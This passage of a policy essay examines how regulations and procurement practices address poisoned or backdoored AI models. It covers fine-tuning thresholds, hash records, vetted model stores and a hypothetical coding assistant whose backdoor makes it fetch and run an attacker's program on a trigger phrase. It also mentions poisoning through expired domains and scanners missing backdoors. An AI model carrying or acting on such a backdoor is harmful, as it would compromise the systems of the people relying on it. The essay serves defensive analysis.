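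The treatment of fine-tuning leaves a larger gap. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the changes it made. Computation for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so for a company that fine-tunes all the weights of a model, the rule amounts to

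$$\text{fine-tuning tokens} > \frac{\text{original training tokens}}{3}$$

If the original trainer used 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to use more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 100 million tokens, or 0.002% of the threshold. Yet Souly and colleagues found that fewer than a hundred poisoned examples in a dataset of that size can be enough to plant a backdoor. So the Act imposes almost no obligations on companies at the stage where planting a backdoor is easiest. Computation is a bad measure of how much harm a change can do, though the threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies paperwork.

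Britain's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a standard that is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Both address poisoning more usefully than the AI Act does. Under both, developers should supply hashes so that users can check a model's files. Anyone who builds on a poorly documented model should record why, and should test a released model again before using it. Developers who train on public web pages should record each page's address and the date they collected it.

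That last record would help with the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and puts poisoned text on it. If an investigator discovered the attack a year later, every developer could check whether it had collected the page after the domain changed hands. The record wouldn't show that anything was wrong before the attack was discovered.

American requirements have weakened. In January 2025, an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) called for contract terms requiring software suppliers to submit statements, with supporting evidence, about how securely they develop their products. A second order that June (Federal Register, 2025) removed that provision. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the existing requirement for such statements and left agencies to decide what to ask for. These rules covered software in general, and a statement about secure programming would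 reveal little about training data.

In its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI, NIST advises developers to check training data for signs of poisoning and to scan models they get from others for malicious content, but the guidance isn't binding. The supply chain guidance that New Zealand and seven other countries published in March 2026 isn't binding either.

The G7's cybersecurity agencies have also worked on a common outline for AI bills of materials. Chang and colleagues suggest that these lists include the models that generated training data or judged answers, and anyone who can update the model after its release. But governments have mostly left it to buyers to demand the lists.

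### Security and testing for large developers

Security rules are supposed to limit what anyone could do, unlike documents, which describe what a developer did. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the buildings that house them.

The EU's code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Its security measures are aimed mainly at theft and unauthorised release. Developers don't have to apply them to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. This exemption makes sense for secrecy but not for protection against tampering, since millions of people might depend on a model that isn't worth stealing.

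California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification as well as theft, including by their own staff. It doesn't set a minimum standard for those protections.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for companies that develop or host AI for it, covering insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. These could become the strictest integrity rules anywhere, but they bind contractors only when the department puts them into its contracts.

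Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations for the rest of the US government. Intelligence agencies should try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms should try to poison the companies' models. NIST should write voluntary standards. DHS should set up a centre for developers and security agencies to share information about threats. Government research agencies should hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

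The poisoning exercises are the most valuable of these ideas. No public test has measured how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model as large as the leading ones, or how much would get through a big company's filters. A firm with permission to run the exercises could measure both. Banerjee and Aarne support their case by claiming that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek's R1. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, but their case doesn't depend on it.

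Fedasiuk suggests treating model hubs as part of the US communications supply chain, which would let the Commerce Department require hubs to record where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He also wants any model offered through American cloud companies to pass minimum safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak tests. The scanning could catch careless attackers. The jailbreak tests would keep out many Chinese models, but they don't check for backdoors, so a backdoored American model that refused harmful requests would pass.

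Testing a large developer also gives a buyer little information about the smaller companies further down the chain. Someone can compress or fine-tune a well-guarded company's model on a laptop, and neither the EU's nor California's security rules would apply to them.

### A public store of vetted models

A government could instead choose a small number of models, examine them thoroughly and keep approved copies for public bodies to use. Lohn's example of OpenSSL is a good argument for public funding of this work, because no single user had enough reason to pay for the software's upkeep.

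A small collection is also much easier to examine than a hub. In a store of 200 models, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would raise about two false alarms, which specialists could investigate by hand. The store could keep every original file and its hash, compress the models itself and publish the hashes of the compressed copies. If somebody later found a backdoor, the store's operators could identify which files to recall and notify everyone who had downloaded them.

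Parts of an American store for vetted open-weight models already exist. The US military's Iron Bank is a collection of software packages that have passed security checks, and a federal service called USAi gives agencies access to a selection of commercial models. Fedasiuk proposes a certificate for model weights, like the safety marks on electrical goods. The House committees want the United States to build an alternative to Chinese open-weight models that companies could afford, which an American store could then offer. None of these would amount to a store whose staff had searched each model for hidden behaviour.

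The biggest risk of a government mark is that people would trust it too much. It would probably encourage them to stop checking models, much as labels like "safe mode" did with file formats. Nobody can certify that a model has no backdoor in the way that an electrical tester can measure whether a kettle gives shocks. In tests, Microsoft's scanner missed some backdoors even of the kind easiest to detect.

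A store would also create a new monoculture. If 500 public bodies chose the same approved model, one missed backdoor would affect all of them, and an intruder in the store could replace the model for everyone. Offering several unrelated models for each task would reduce the first risk, and having each body check signatures against a key kept elsewhere would reduce the second. A store would also be slow to add new models. Models go out of date within months, so a ministry might have to choose between a vetted old model and an unvetted new one.

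### A ministry buys a coding assistant

Suppose a ministry wants to buy an assistant that writes and runs code for its IT department. The vendor, a small software company, fine-tuned AceReason-Nemotron-7B on 20,000 examples and compressed the result. Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA had each trained the model before the vendor did, so any of the four could have planted a backdoor. Nothing suggests that any of them did, but suppose someone had planted one that made the assistant download and run a program when it read a certain phrase in a file.

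| Approach | What the ministry would ask | What it would learn about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order | Does any part of this come from DeepSeek? | Nothing, but it would reject the product if the vendor knew and admitted the ancestry |
| EU AI Act | What summary of the training content has the provider published? | Nothing, unless the summary named an obviously suspicious source |
| British code and ETSI standard | Where are the hashes, the data records and the results of the vendor's own tests? | Whether someone swapped a file, and perhaps where the poison came from once somebody had discovered it |
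| Security rules for large developers | How did the developer guard its training? | Nothing direct, and nothing at all about the vendor |
| Public store | Is this exact file on the approved list, and which tests did it pass? | Possibly that it exists, if it always produced the same output |

Only the US order would certainly make the ministry reject this product, as long as somebody traced the model back two steps. The ministry would have to reject it whether or not the model contained a backdoor. If the vendor had planted a backdoor, it could avoid this rejection by building on one of NVIDIA's own models and planting the same backdoor there.

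The EU AI Act would require little paperwork in this case. Under the Commission's guidelines, Alibaba would be the only provider of the general-purpose model, because DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the vendor probably each used far less than a third of the original training computation. The model's open licence would exempt Alibaba from most of the documentation. A coding assistant for an IT department is also unlikely to count as a high-risk system. If it did, the Act would require measures against poisoned data and models where appropriate, though the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

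The ministry would therefore learn more from its contract than from the law. Cisco advises companies to look into a model's ancestry, the other models and data used in its training, its behaviour, and who can control it in use. The ministry could ask the vendor for a list of every parent model and every model that produced training data, a copy of the weights, the 20,000 examples, and notice of any update. If the vendor hosts the assistant and refuses to release the weights, the ministry could ask it to let an outside specialist inspect them.

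With the weights, the specialist could run Cisco's tool to check the model's claimed ancestry. They could also compress a clean copy of AceReason-Nemotron-7B in the same way and compare it with the product to see what the vendor changed. Reading 20,000 examples at 24 seconds each would take one person about 17 eight-hour days, which is reasonable for an important purchase. This would be a fairly good check on a careless vendor, but a vendor that had planted the backdoor could remove the poisoned examples before handing over the set.

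None of this covers what Alibaba, DeepSeek or NVIDIA put into the model earlier, because the clean copy would contain it too. The specialist could try a backdoor scanner, but the ministry should still run the assistant on a machine that holds no passwords and can download programs only from a short list of approved addresses. If the trigger phrase turned up in a file, the assistant would try to download the attacker's program and fail, and the blocked request would appear in the ministry's logs.
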